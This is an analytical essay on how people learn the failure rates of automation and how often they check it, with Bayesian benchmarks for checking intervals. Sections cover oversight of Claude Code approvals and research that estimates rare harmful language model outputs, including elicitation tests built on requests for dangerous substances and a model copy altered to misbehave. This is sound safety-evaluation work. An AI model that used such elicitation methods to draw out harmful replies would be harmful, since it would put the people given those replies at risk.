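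A more elaborate version, the two-kernel delta rule, keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by a large amount, which suggests that the automation has changed. Suppose both estimates start at 90%, the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.5, and the person switches when the difference exceeds 30 percentage points. After one error, the slow estimate is 85.5% and the fast one is 45%, so the person reports 45%. If the automation is right next time, the estimates become 86.2% and 72.5%. The difference is now only about 14 points, so the person reports 86.2%, which is close to the original 90%.

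The two-kernel rule fitted the estimates best in seven of the eight conditions, though some participants showed no sign of learning. Among participants whose data clearly favored one model, no more than 9% in any condition were best described as giving every past outcome equal weight. Since the aid's reliability usually changed, giving more weight to recent outcomes was reasonable in these experiments.

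It could be a poor policy for rare failures. The aid was at most 95% reliable, so it was wrong at least once in 20 decisions on average, or at least 50 times as often as the threshold of 1 in 1,000. Suppose an operator applies the simple delta rule to a much better machine, with a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial estimate that one output in ten is wrong. After 90 correct outputs in a row, the estimated error rate falls below 1 in 1,000 and the operator stops checking. By the rule of three, those 90 outputs rule out only error rates above about 1 in 30.

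An error would raise the estimate again, but only for about 77 outputs. If the machine is wrong once in 500 outputs and the operator learns whether every output was right, even the ones they didn't check, they will check about 14% of the outputs instead of all of them. If they learn only from their own checks, they will stop checking for good after the first long run without an error. People may learn more slowly from automation they know is very reliable. The researchers also suggested that experts with long experience might revise their estimates only occasionally, when something notable happens.

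Barron and Yechiam found that people can overestimate a risk and still act as if it were small, so even accurate estimates would not guarantee enough checking. A model of operators has to cover both their estimates and their actions. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) modeled how people decide whether to consult an assistant for visual search and whether to rely on it, with each decision based on remembered cases.

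*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability*, published online in *Human Factors* on March 19, 2026, examines how people's estimates depend on how much experience they have and how noticeable the errors are. It distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell that one machine is more reliable than another, from calibration, which is how close the estimates are to the true figures. An operator needs calibration to choose how often to check a single machine, because they can know that it fails less often than the old one without knowing how often it fails.

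### After the first failure

Operators of good automation may see only one failure in years, so their reaction to it matters. The proposed "first-failure effect" is that this failure has what *Learning From the Slips of Others* calls a "strong anchoring effect" on how people deal with the automation afterwards. Wickens and Xu argued in 2002 that trust and reliance fall more after the first failure than after later ones. The evidence is limited and mixed. Supporters cite Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment and a 2007 study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, while Wickens, Helleberg and Xu found evidence against the effect in 2002.

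A strong reaction to a first failure can be justified. Under the Jeffreys prior, an operator who has seen 900 correct outputs estimates the error rate at 1 in 1,802. If the next output is wrong, the estimate triples to 1 in 601. A second error immediately afterward raises it to 1 in 361, an increase of only two-thirds. The first error also moves the estimate above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the operator should start checking every output and continue until about 600 more correct outputs bring the estimate back to the threshold. The first-failure effect is therefore a bias only if the reaction is too large or lasts too long.

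Drivers' reaction to automation failures may have ended too soon in a simulator experiment by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), reported in *How Can I Trust You?*. The automation steered the car and kept its speed, while the 40 drivers could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. In the last of three drives, each about 15 minutes long, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for around 20 seconds. Half of the drivers experienced this early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could be due to chance.

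Among the drivers whose car failed early, trust recovered gradually, but monitoring returned to normal as quickly as it had risen. The researchers found no evidence that these drivers watched the road more at the end of the drive than at the start, though the sample was only 19 people. Two failures in a quarter of an hour ought to have made them more watchful for the rest of the drive, although a fault that is easy to notice requires fewer checks, and a strong swerve can attract the attention of someone who is watching a video.

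The same drivers did respond to danger they could see. In an earlier drive with heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and money at stake, they spent 27% of the time looking at the video, compared with 42% in good conditions. They may have found it easier to judge the risk from the weather than from the memory of a failure.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* describes what happened when automation failed at the end of a series of reliable drives. Of 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, and eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Two drivers hit the obstacle. The late reactions show that drivers were unprepared, but not how much of this came from underweighting rare failures, because a driver who had judged the failure rate correctly might also have been looking elsewhere.

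Trust ratings can even rise after a failure and fall after a block of error-free trials, as they did in the robot experiment reported in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*. A researcher who wants to know whether people check too little should therefore record their checks rather than ask how much they trust the machine.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

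AI programming agents now provide field data on how people check automation. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands, and by default it used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, although it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The company was explaining why it had made a mode with fewer interruptions the default, and it reports that this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

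The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people check. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, and so would someone who refused 3% at random. To tell these reviewers apart, a company would need to know whether they read the requests, or to include some harmful requests in a protected test environment and count how many they refused.

Supervision also changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share rises to more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing approval in advance with watching the work and stepping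 in when it goes wrong.

Underweighting rare failures would produce this change, but so could a correct response to good evidence. Suppose an unnoticed serious error is 1,000 times as bad as having to review a session. A user who has reviewed 750 sessions without finding such an error should stop reviewing under the Jeffreys prior, which requires 499 such sessions, but continue under the uniform prior, which requires 998. Automatically approved sessions count toward these totals only if the user would have learned of a serious error anyway.

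The figures have other possible explanations. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's account, notes that users start with settings that require them to approve each action, and that some of the change may come from users loosening these settings as they learn what the agent can do. The agent also improved during the period, so later sessions were less risky than earlier ones. And people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who soon gave up.

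### Telling the explanations apart

Operators may check less because they underweight rare failures, because their evidence justifies it, because checks are tedious, or because they have other work. Checking takes effort and time away from other work, so an operator who checks less for either reason may still be checking at the optimal rate (eutactic). To demonstrate underweighting, an experimenter has to hold effort and other work constant and show that people check less than their own evidence justifies.

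| Explanation | A test that would single it out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Underweighting | Change how often a check pays, but not its average benefit | A large effect in the bonus experiment by Roth and colleagues |
| Correct response to evidence | Give people different records and see whether their checking differs by the right amount | Hard to judge, because few experiments report records and checks together |
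| Effort | Make checks easier without making them pay more often | A small effect in the same experiment by Roth and colleagues |
| Competing tasks | Remove the other tasks | Much better detection in the 1993 flight simulation, but no benefit to other tasks in Bowden and colleagues' experiment |

People probably underweight rare failures when checking resembles a series of quick, repeated gambles. Studies of people supervising automation still seem to lack the crucial comparison between described and experienced failure rates. Bowden and colleagues gave participants descriptions, but no matching series of failures. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 pictures with the help of an aid, and half then learned how many errors it had made. Everyone had experience of the aid, so no group relied on the description alone. The researchers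 who compared the eight models of learning mentioned only as a possibility that people respond differently to a reliability they have read about and one they have experienced.

A direct test would not be difficult. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 50 outputs, and participants lose 1 point for each check and 100 for each error they miss. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1 in 100, so the best policy is to check every output. One group is told the error rate, while a second sees every outcome but is not told the rate. A third sees only the outcomes of the outputs it checks, which would show how much selective feedback adds to any underweighting. Over 500 outputs there would be ten errors on average, and missing five would lose as many points as checking every output. Only about 3% of people in the second group would see fewer than five errors, so most would have good evidence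 that checking is worthwhile, unlike many participants in the contract study.

Such an experiment could show that people underweight an error rate of 1 in 50, but not how they treat a rate of 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a participant would need to see about 15,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of encountering a single error. At five seconds each, that would take almost 21 hours.

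## Can developers or pooled records supply the rate?

An operator who has never seen a failure can get help estimating the failure rate. Other people run the same machine, its developer tested it before selling it, and an employer could collect their records and tell every operator the result. How well this works depends mostly on how rare the failure is and how closely the operator's machine and work resemble those in the records.

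### What a shared record can settle

By the rule of three, one operator would need 75 years without a fault to rule out a rate above one fault in 50,000 hours, but 75 operators with identical systems would need only one fault-free year each. Pooling records also reduces the effect of chance. If the true rate is one fault in 500 hours, one operator in six sees no faults in 900 hours, but a hundred operators running for 900 hours each see about 180 in total, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%.

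For one-off errors, operators can afford the evidence if they share the checking. Bringing the upper bound down to the threshold c/L takes about 3L/c outputs, all checked and found correct. At a cost of c per check, the total is 3L, or three times the loss from one missed error. Cheaper checks don't reduce this total, because they lower the threshold and the operator then needs more of them. With the usual numbers, a pharmacist working alone spends 3,000 units. If 100 pharmacies share the work, each checks 30 bottles.

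The shared record includes only bottles that somebody checked, so whoever collects the records has to ask each pharmacy how many bottles it checked as well as how many errors it found.

### When no test is long enough

These examples are easy because the threshold is only 1 in 1,000. If a missed error is a billion times as bad as a check, the operator needs to know whether the error rate is above one in a billion. Life-critical software, such as the programs that fly aircraft, has to meet requirements about this strict.

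Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. One failure would also give only a rough estimate of the rate.

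Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures reaches the required rate after 23 bugs have been removed. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend held that far.

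Running two separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem either. Suppose each fails on one input in 100,000. If they fail independently, both fail together on one input in 10 billion. If 1% of one program's failures come from a mistake the other shares, they fail together on about one in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low rates.

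Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also argued that people often required more reliability from critical software than anyone could demonstrate. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they trace the argument to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. Even a long record without failures falls far short of demonstrating such a rate. In a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior for the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After a million hours without failure, the system therefore has a 1-in-2 chance of lasting another million, but only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting another billion.

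### Fatal crashes and ordinary ones

The same record can establish the rate of one kind of failure but not of another. Kalra and Paddock (2016) found in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 100 deaths, which at the human rate would mean driving about 10 billion miles.

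When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a statement by Paddock in the trade publication GlobalSpec. By late 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had published crash data for more than 100 million miles. That is still too few to establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 37% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death.

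The rate for crashes of all kinds can be estimated after far fewer miles. Peter Bishop, writing on a mailing list for safety engineers, read a figure of 1 million miles from the report's graph, a distance 100 cars could drive in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to meet the same conditions as the human drivers in the comparison, and equally often. Miles driven in a few warm cities are weak evidence about crash rates in snow or on country roads.

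In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on the same list, one engineer objected that Kalra and Paddock treated mileage as the only thing known about a car. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the miles add to confidence they already have. This view seems more realistic, but the engineer conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

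### Forecasting failures of AI models

Developers can test some systems much faster than anyone uses them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Language models can also be tested quickly, but they answer billions of queries a day, and a person or a program has to judge the replies.

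In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method uses the variation in a model's replies to the same query. A query that got a safe reply once may get a harmful one on another attempt, and the researchers call the probability of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability. By measuring it, a tester can see which queries are more likely to fail, even if none failed in the test.

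The researchers then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) often shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose that one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 1 in 9 million (−ln Q = 16), and one in 1,000 exceeds 1 in 3,000 (−ln Q = 8). If −ln Q keeps halving, one query in 10,000 exceeds about 1 in 55, and one in 100,000 exceeds about 1 in 7. A developer who saw no harmful reply to 1,000 test queries should then expect the first 100,000 user queries to include one with at least a 1 in 7 chance or so of producing a harmful reply.

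Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The table converts their average errors into factors and compares their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

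| Quantity forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The first row seems to conflict with the claim that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. For persistent faults, an error of a factor of ten multiplies the cost by only 1.74, but an error of a factor of 3,000 multiplies it by more than 27. An operator would not know whether their forecast was among the 72% or the 28%.

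To decide whether to check each reply, an operator needs the average failure rate over all the queries they send, not the highest elicitation probability. If one query in 100,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is 1 in 200,000.

The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. If one query in 5,000 is of an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none, while 100,000 queries from users would include about 20. In that case, the line fitted to the test results describes only the safer queries.

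On toxic prompts from real users, the forecast was too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 and got a figure about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high. They generated the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so their queries may have been less varied than real traffic, but the two studies also differed in the models and behaviors they tested.

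Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the forecast line, rather than changing the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for safety did.

Testers can also provoke failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes doing this with a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often. Suppose the copy gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and each such reply is 100,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. A thousand replies from the copy would contain about 100 harmful ones. Counting each as a hundred-thousandth of a failure gives an estimate of one in a million for the original, without the millions of replies that direct testing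 would require. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous.

Methods of this kind err in different directions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several on small models and found that those that tend to overestimate did better when the penalties for high and low estimates were unequal. One reason to prefer high estimates for monitoring is that assuming a rate 100 times too low loses ten times as many units as assuming one 100 times too high.

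For failures that are less rare, developers can use real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method from OpenAI in which researchers take past conversations with users, have a new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. The developer can publish the expected rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the method loses resolution when failures become rare enough. It is also hardest to apply to models that use tools, such as the agents whose commands programmers approve, because the tester may have to recreate the files or websites that the model was working on.

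### An average that fits nobody

Even an accurate average may be wrong for a particular operator. Suppose that silent faults occur once in 50,000 hours at 90 plants and once in 500 hours at ten others, where the power supply is poor. The average rate, which no plant actually has, is one fault in about 4,600 hours, and the best interval between checks for that rate is three hours. Checking every three hours costs each of the ten plants with poor power about 3.4 units an hour, when the best interval for its own fault rate would cost 2. It costs each of the other 90 plants 0.36 units an hour, when their best interval would cost 0.2.

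The damage can be greater with one-off errors. Suppose 95 pharmacies have machines that are wrong once in 10,000 bottles, and five have machines that are wrong once in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,700, which is below the threshold, so an employer who relies on it will tell everyone not to check. The five pharmacies then lose 10 units per bottle instead of the 1 unit they would lose by checking.

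The mix of tasks has a similar effect. Suppose an AI program is wrong once in 10,000 routine tasks and once in 50 difficult ones. A user whose work is 1% difficult tasks gets one error in about every 3,300 outputs, and a user whose work is 20% difficult tasks gets one in about every 245. Neither user's overall rate is much use to the other. A developer who published separate rates for the two kinds of task would help both users more, since both should check the difficult outputs and not the routine ones.

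Software updates shorten the usable record. If 75 operators share a system whose developer replaces the software every month, they collect only 12,500 hours with each version. A month without faults puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 4,200 hours, and lowering that bound to 1 in 50,000 before the next update would take 900 operators. Earlier hours still count if the developer can show that an update left the likely causes of faults unchanged. Otherwise, frequent repairs can improve a system while making its current failure rate harder to know.

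### What people do with a stated rate

Operators may rely on a machine more appropriately if their employer has a good figure for that machine's failure rate and tells them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* summarises earlier research in which people who were not told an aid's reliability formed unrealistic expectations, while those who knew it relied on the aid more appropriately. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated aid for telling friendly soldiers from hostile ones, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their reliance to the aid's reliability better than the others.

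A stated figure can also be wrong. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave people an aid that was 75% reliable but told some it was 90% reliable and others 60%. One experiment lasted two days and another four. At first, people believed the figure they were given. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% no longer differed from the aid's actual reliability, but those told 60% kept underestimating it until the end.

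Experience therefore corrected the overstated figure but not the understated one. This is reassuring only for aids that fail often. If an aid is said to be right 90% of the time but is wrong a quarter of the time, its users will soon notice. If an employer says that silent faults occur once in 50,000 hours and the true rate is once in 500, 92% of operators will get through their first 40-hour week without a fault, and some will still have had none months later.

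People's beliefs also had little effect on their behavior. The groups in both experiments used the aid to a similar extent, and their use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. But in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment, reliability that people expected but had not experienced did affect whether they noticed a failure. Employers should therefore judge whether a stated rate has worked by how often operators check, since operators may repeat the figure correctly and still ignore it.

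### Planting errors on purpose

Employers can also create failures at a rate they know. Software at airport checkpoints inserts artificial images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, then displays a message telling the screener that the image was a test. Because the employer knows how many images the software inserted, it can calculate the share each screener caught.

A pharmacy could do the same by planting 50 wrongly filled bottles among 10,000. If a pharmacist who checks every bottle catches 40 of them, the pharmacist detects about 80% of planted errors, but that score is just as likely whether the machine itself misfills one bottle in 1,000 or one in a million.

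The score helps estimate the real error rate only when combined with a count of real errors. If the same pharmacist finds two real errors, the best guess is that there were 2.5. If the pharmacist finds none, the 10,000 checks count as 8,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 2,700. Both calculations assume that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, but a pharmacist may easily spot a planted tablet of the wrong color and miss a real one of the wrong strength.

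Planted errors may also change how often people check. Roth and colleagues found that people checked much more when checking was rewarded in most rounds, and finding a planted error could provide a similar reward. That would help where operators underweight a rare failure that is worth looking for. But if the machine is wrong once in 100,000 bottles, each check costs 1 unit and saves an average of a hundredth of a unit. An employer who uses planted errors to keep the pharmacist checking every bottle is then training the pharmacist to check too often. The planted bottles do no harm if the employer removes them before they reach a patient, and the benchmark's failure rate should not include them.

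## What should the benchmark be if the operator has to learn the rate?

When nobody can tell an operator the failure rate, a fair benchmark has to allow for the operator's ignorance without excusing every belief. A learner benchmark is the best rate of checking for someone who started from a stated prior and updated it correctly on the evidence they have seen since. The analyst has to write down the prior, so that others can dispute it, and takes the evidence from the operator's own record.

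### An interval that lengthens with experience

For persistent faults, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which covers every positive failure rate and has two settings, a and b. Its density at a rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. An operator who holds this prior has about as much information as someone who has already seen a faults in b hours, so b measures the prior in hours of experience. The probability of seeing n faults in t hours of work is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with n added to a and t added to b, so the operator's new estimate is

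mean rate = (a + n)/(b + t)

The hourly cost of checking every T hours, c/T + λkT/2, is linear in λ, so the operator needs only this mean to choose an interval, and the best one is

T = √(2c(b + t)/(k(a + n)))

As long as no fault appears, only t changes, and the interval grows as √(b + t). A rational learner therefore checks less often the longer the automation runs without a fault.

Suppose that a is 1 and b is 100, so the operator initially expects one fault in 100 hours. With the usual costs, the first interval between checks is 0.45 hours, or 27 minutes. It grows to 54 minutes after 300 hours without a fault and to 108 minutes after 1,500 hours. After ten working years without a fault, or 20,000 hours, it is still only 6.3 hours. The operator never has grounds to stop checking altogether, whereas one who took the observed frequency of zero as the true rate would stop.

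By this standard, a decline in checking is a sign of complacency only if it is steeper than the formula allows, though researchers have often treated a decline itself as a sign. In the half-hour experiment with a single failure, a participant whose prior was equivalent to having seen one failure in ten minutes should have let the interval between checks grow by a factor of 1.7 after 20 faultless minutes.

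The formula assumes a steady failure rate and an employer who cares only about average costs. If one long fault could bankrupt a company, the company would also care how uncertain the rate was and would check more often.

### The lucky operator

Suppose two operators start from this prior and each work 900 hours. One sees no faults and should now check every 1.41 hours. The other sees one fault and should check every hour. If the true rate is one fault in 500 hours, the true-rate benchmark is also one hour, so by that benchmark the second operator is eutactic and the first is complacent. Both reasoned in the same way about identical systems, and their ratings differ only because one happened to see a fault.

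About 17% of operators would be that lucky. More than half would see two or more faults, and under the learner benchmark they should check at least every 49 minutes, which is sceptical by the true-rate benchmark. The lucky operator's longer interval raises the loss from 2 to 2.12 units an hour, and "complacent" seems too strong a word for a 6% increase.

The learner benchmark is not always more lenient than the true-rate benchmark. Suppose a third operator has seen three faults in 900 hours and also checks every 1.41 hours. Under the learner benchmark, this operator should check every 42 minutes and is therefore complacent, while the lucky operator with the same interval is not. Both get the same verdict under the true-rate benchmark. A clean record does not justify every interval, either. An operator who checks every five hours is acting as if faults came once in 12,500 hours, and starting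 from this prior, 900 hours without a fault cannot justify that estimate.

To apply the learner benchmark, an investigator has to know both what each operator had seen and how often they looked. Most experiments on complacency recorded only one of these.

### How much the first failure should matter

All three priors in the table have a mean a/b of one fault in 100 hours, so they give the same best interval on the first day. They differ in how fast the operator should learn, because the first fault shortens the best interval by a factor of √((a + 1)/a), which is large when a is small.

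| Prior | First interval | After 900 hours and no faults | After 900 hours and one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 10 | 0.45 hours | 4.27 hours | 1.29 hours |
| a = 1, b = 100 | 0.45 hours | 1.41 hours | 1.00 hours |
| a = 10, b = 1,000 | 0.45 hours | 0.62 hours | 0.59 hours |

An operator with the prior in the top row thinks the system is probably excellent but might be terrible. Half of that prior's probability lies on rates below one fault in about 17,000 hours, but a few very high rates pull the mean up to one in 100 hours. A long period without faults makes the low rates even more likely, and then a single fault makes most of them implausible. An operator with the prior in the bottom row is already fairly sure of the rate, so one more or one fewer fault changes their estimate little.

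An operator who held the first prior would be right to cut the interval from more than four hours to 77 minutes after a single fault, even though this looks like panic. Researchers studying the proposed first-failure effect would therefore have to ask participants what they expected beforehand to tell whether they overreacted.

### Checks that buy information

Operators learn about persistent faults at almost the same speed however often they check, so the formula above can ignore the value of learning. With one-off errors, operators learn nothing from outputs they don't check, so a benchmark that ignores the value of learning can be badly wrong.

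Suppose a pharmacist believes there is a 10% chance that a new dispensing machine is bad and fills 0.5% of bottles wrongly, and a 90% chance that it is good and fills only 0.02% wrongly. The average error rate is 0.068%, or about 1 in 1,470. That is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so under a short-sighted rule, which counts only the error a check might catch, the pharmacist doesn't check the first bottle. An unchecked bottle doesn't change the pharmacist's beliefs, so under the same rule every later bottle goes unchecked too. If the machine is bad, it will misfill about 500 of the next 100,000 bottles, at a cost of 500,000 units. Checking all of them would have cost 100,000, so the rule wastes 400,000 units.

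The pharmacist could instead check the first 1,000 bottles, which costs at most 1,000 units. This would find an average of five errors if the machine is bad and 0.2 if it is good. With these two rates, further checking is worth its cost once the probability that the machine is bad exceeds 1 in 6. Finding no errors lowers that probability from 10% to about 0.1%, and finding one lowers it to about 2%. Finding two raises it to 36%. The pharmacist should therefore stop checking if the first 1,000 bottles contain no errors or one, and keep checking every bottle if they contain two or more. This rule identifies 96% of bad machines and mistakes about 2% of good ones for bad.

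| Policy for 100,000 bottles | Cost if the machine is bad | Cost if it is good | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 500,000 | 20,000 | 68,000 |
| Check every bottle | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Check 1,000, then decide | 115,900 | 22,200 | 31,600 |
| Know from the start which machine it is | 100,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |

The trial removes about nine-tenths of the cost of not knowing the rate. Its thousand checks catch errors that would have cost 680 units on average, so its net cost is 320 units. It is worth running if the pharmacist expects to use the machine for more than about 1,900 bottles in all.

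This partly removes the circularity in the benchmark for one-off errors. The analyst no longer needs the true error rate to say how many outputs to check, but does need a prior and an estimate of how long the machine will stay in use.

An operator could do better than a fixed trial of 1,000 bottles by reconsidering after every bottle, since each error multiplies the odds that the machine is bad by 25, and it takes about 670 correct bottles in a row to cancel one error. The machine may also change over time. If each bottle brings a 1 in 100,000 chance that a good machine turns bad, the probability of a bad machine passes 1 in 6 again about 18,000 bottles after a clean trial. A pharmacist following the short-sighted rule would then resume checking, and one who valued information would do so earlier. The ideal schedule soon becomes difficult to calculate. *Human exploration strategically balances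 approaching and avoiding uncertainty* notes that the best strategies for reducing uncertainty are generally difficult to calculate, especially for people with limited memory, and that looking where one is most uncertain is often an efficient substitute. A benchmark for human operators should probably accept any sensible trial rather than demand the optimal one.

### Observing or betting

Psychologists have a task that makes people choose between information and reward. *The role of working memory in information acquisition and decision making* (Rakow, Newell and Zougkou, 2010) describes the version that Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards used in 1966. In each of 1,000 rounds, one of two lights came on. Participants could either watch to see which it was and earn nothing, or bet on one of the lights without seeing the result. A correct bet won 5 cents and a wrong one lost 5 cents. One light came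 on in 70% of rounds for some participants and 60% for others.

If the percentages never change, the best plan is to watch for a while at the start, decide which light comes on more often, and bet on it for the rest of the session. Tversky and Edwards's participants watched about ten times as often as this plan requires. They also spread their observations over the whole session, so they placed their early bets without information they collected only later.

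Practice seems to help. In their second experiment, Rakow and colleagues had 56 students play six games of 100 rounds. Over the six games, the number of separate spells of watching per game almost halved, and each spell became about twice as long, which is closer to the ideal of one long look at the start. Some of the students had to count tones while they played, which slowed their responses but had no clear effect on how much they watched or how they bet. However, counting tones does not require looking away, as a tracking task in a flight simulator does.

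People may also keep looking because they suspect that things will change. Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, had 108 people play five games of 50 rounds each. One light came on with 70% probability. In half of the conditions, this favored light stayed the same throughout each game. In the other half, it switched partway through four of the five games. A learner who allows for a switch grows less confident with every round spent betting instead of watching, because a switch could have happened unseen. Eventually the learner has to look again. Participants in the changing games watched more in the later rounds of each game, but those in the unchanging games kept watching too. On average, participants in the unchanging games behaved as if the favored light had a 3.5% chance of switching in each round, when the true chance was zero. Those in the changing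 games behaved as if the chance was 7.5%, when it was 1.6%.

These figures are rough because they come from fitting a model with ten adjustable numbers to 25 blocks of data per person. Still, Navarro and Newell give a good reason for erring in this direction. In their example, a learner who wrongly assumes that switches happen scores 21 points instead of 29, while one who wrongly assumes that they never happen scores −11 instead of 15. Similarly, an operator loses more by underestimating the failure rate than by overestimating it.

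The experiment also separated the effect of being told about switches from the effect of experiencing them. Before the first game, the researchers told one group to expect occasional switches. In that game, participants who saw identical lights watched equally often in both groups. In the third and fifth games, participants who saw identical lights watched more if they were in the group that had experienced switches. Each comparison uses only about a third of the participants, but the results suggest that employers should not expect operators to keep checking a machine merely because they have been told it may deteriorate.

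*Learning and choosing in an uncertain world* (Navarro, Newell and Schulze, 2016) compares unchanging and changing games. According to *To observe or to bet?* (Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik, 2024), the 2016 study found that adults who repeat the task can learn to watch a nearly optimal amount. In the best of its four models of how people do this, a person keeps a running tally of the evidence for each option, gradually forgets old observations, and bets once the tally passes a threshold. The threshold falls late in the game, which makes sense because fewer rounds are left in which to use what one learns.

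A group can look often enough on average even if some of its members never look. Yiu and colleagues had 60 adults play a 12-round version of the game in which a character was behind one of two doors and each correct bet on the door won a coin. For 40 of these adults, the best plan was to look once and then bet. They looked 1.4 times on average, slightly more than necessary, but 14 of them never looked. Eight of these 14 knew that the character was always behind the same door. One look would have guaranteed them 11 coins, while staying with a door chosen blindly won six on average. Some of them may have thought that a practice game had already shown them the right door. Still, an employer who knows only that operators check enough on average cannot conclude that most of them do.

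People will also give up reward for information when a single choice determines both. Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues (2021), in *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation*, asked 24 people to choose repeatedly between two shapes, one of which usually won a point while the other usually lost one. The shapes swapped roles every 17 to 23 rounds without warning, and participants saw results only for choices on one side of the screen. When the better shape was on the side that hid results, participants chose the worse one, whose result they would see, 34% of the time, giving up an average of 1.4 points. Some of these choices must have been mistakes about which shape was better, but probably not all, because participants chose the worse shape only 13% of the time when it was on the side that hid results.

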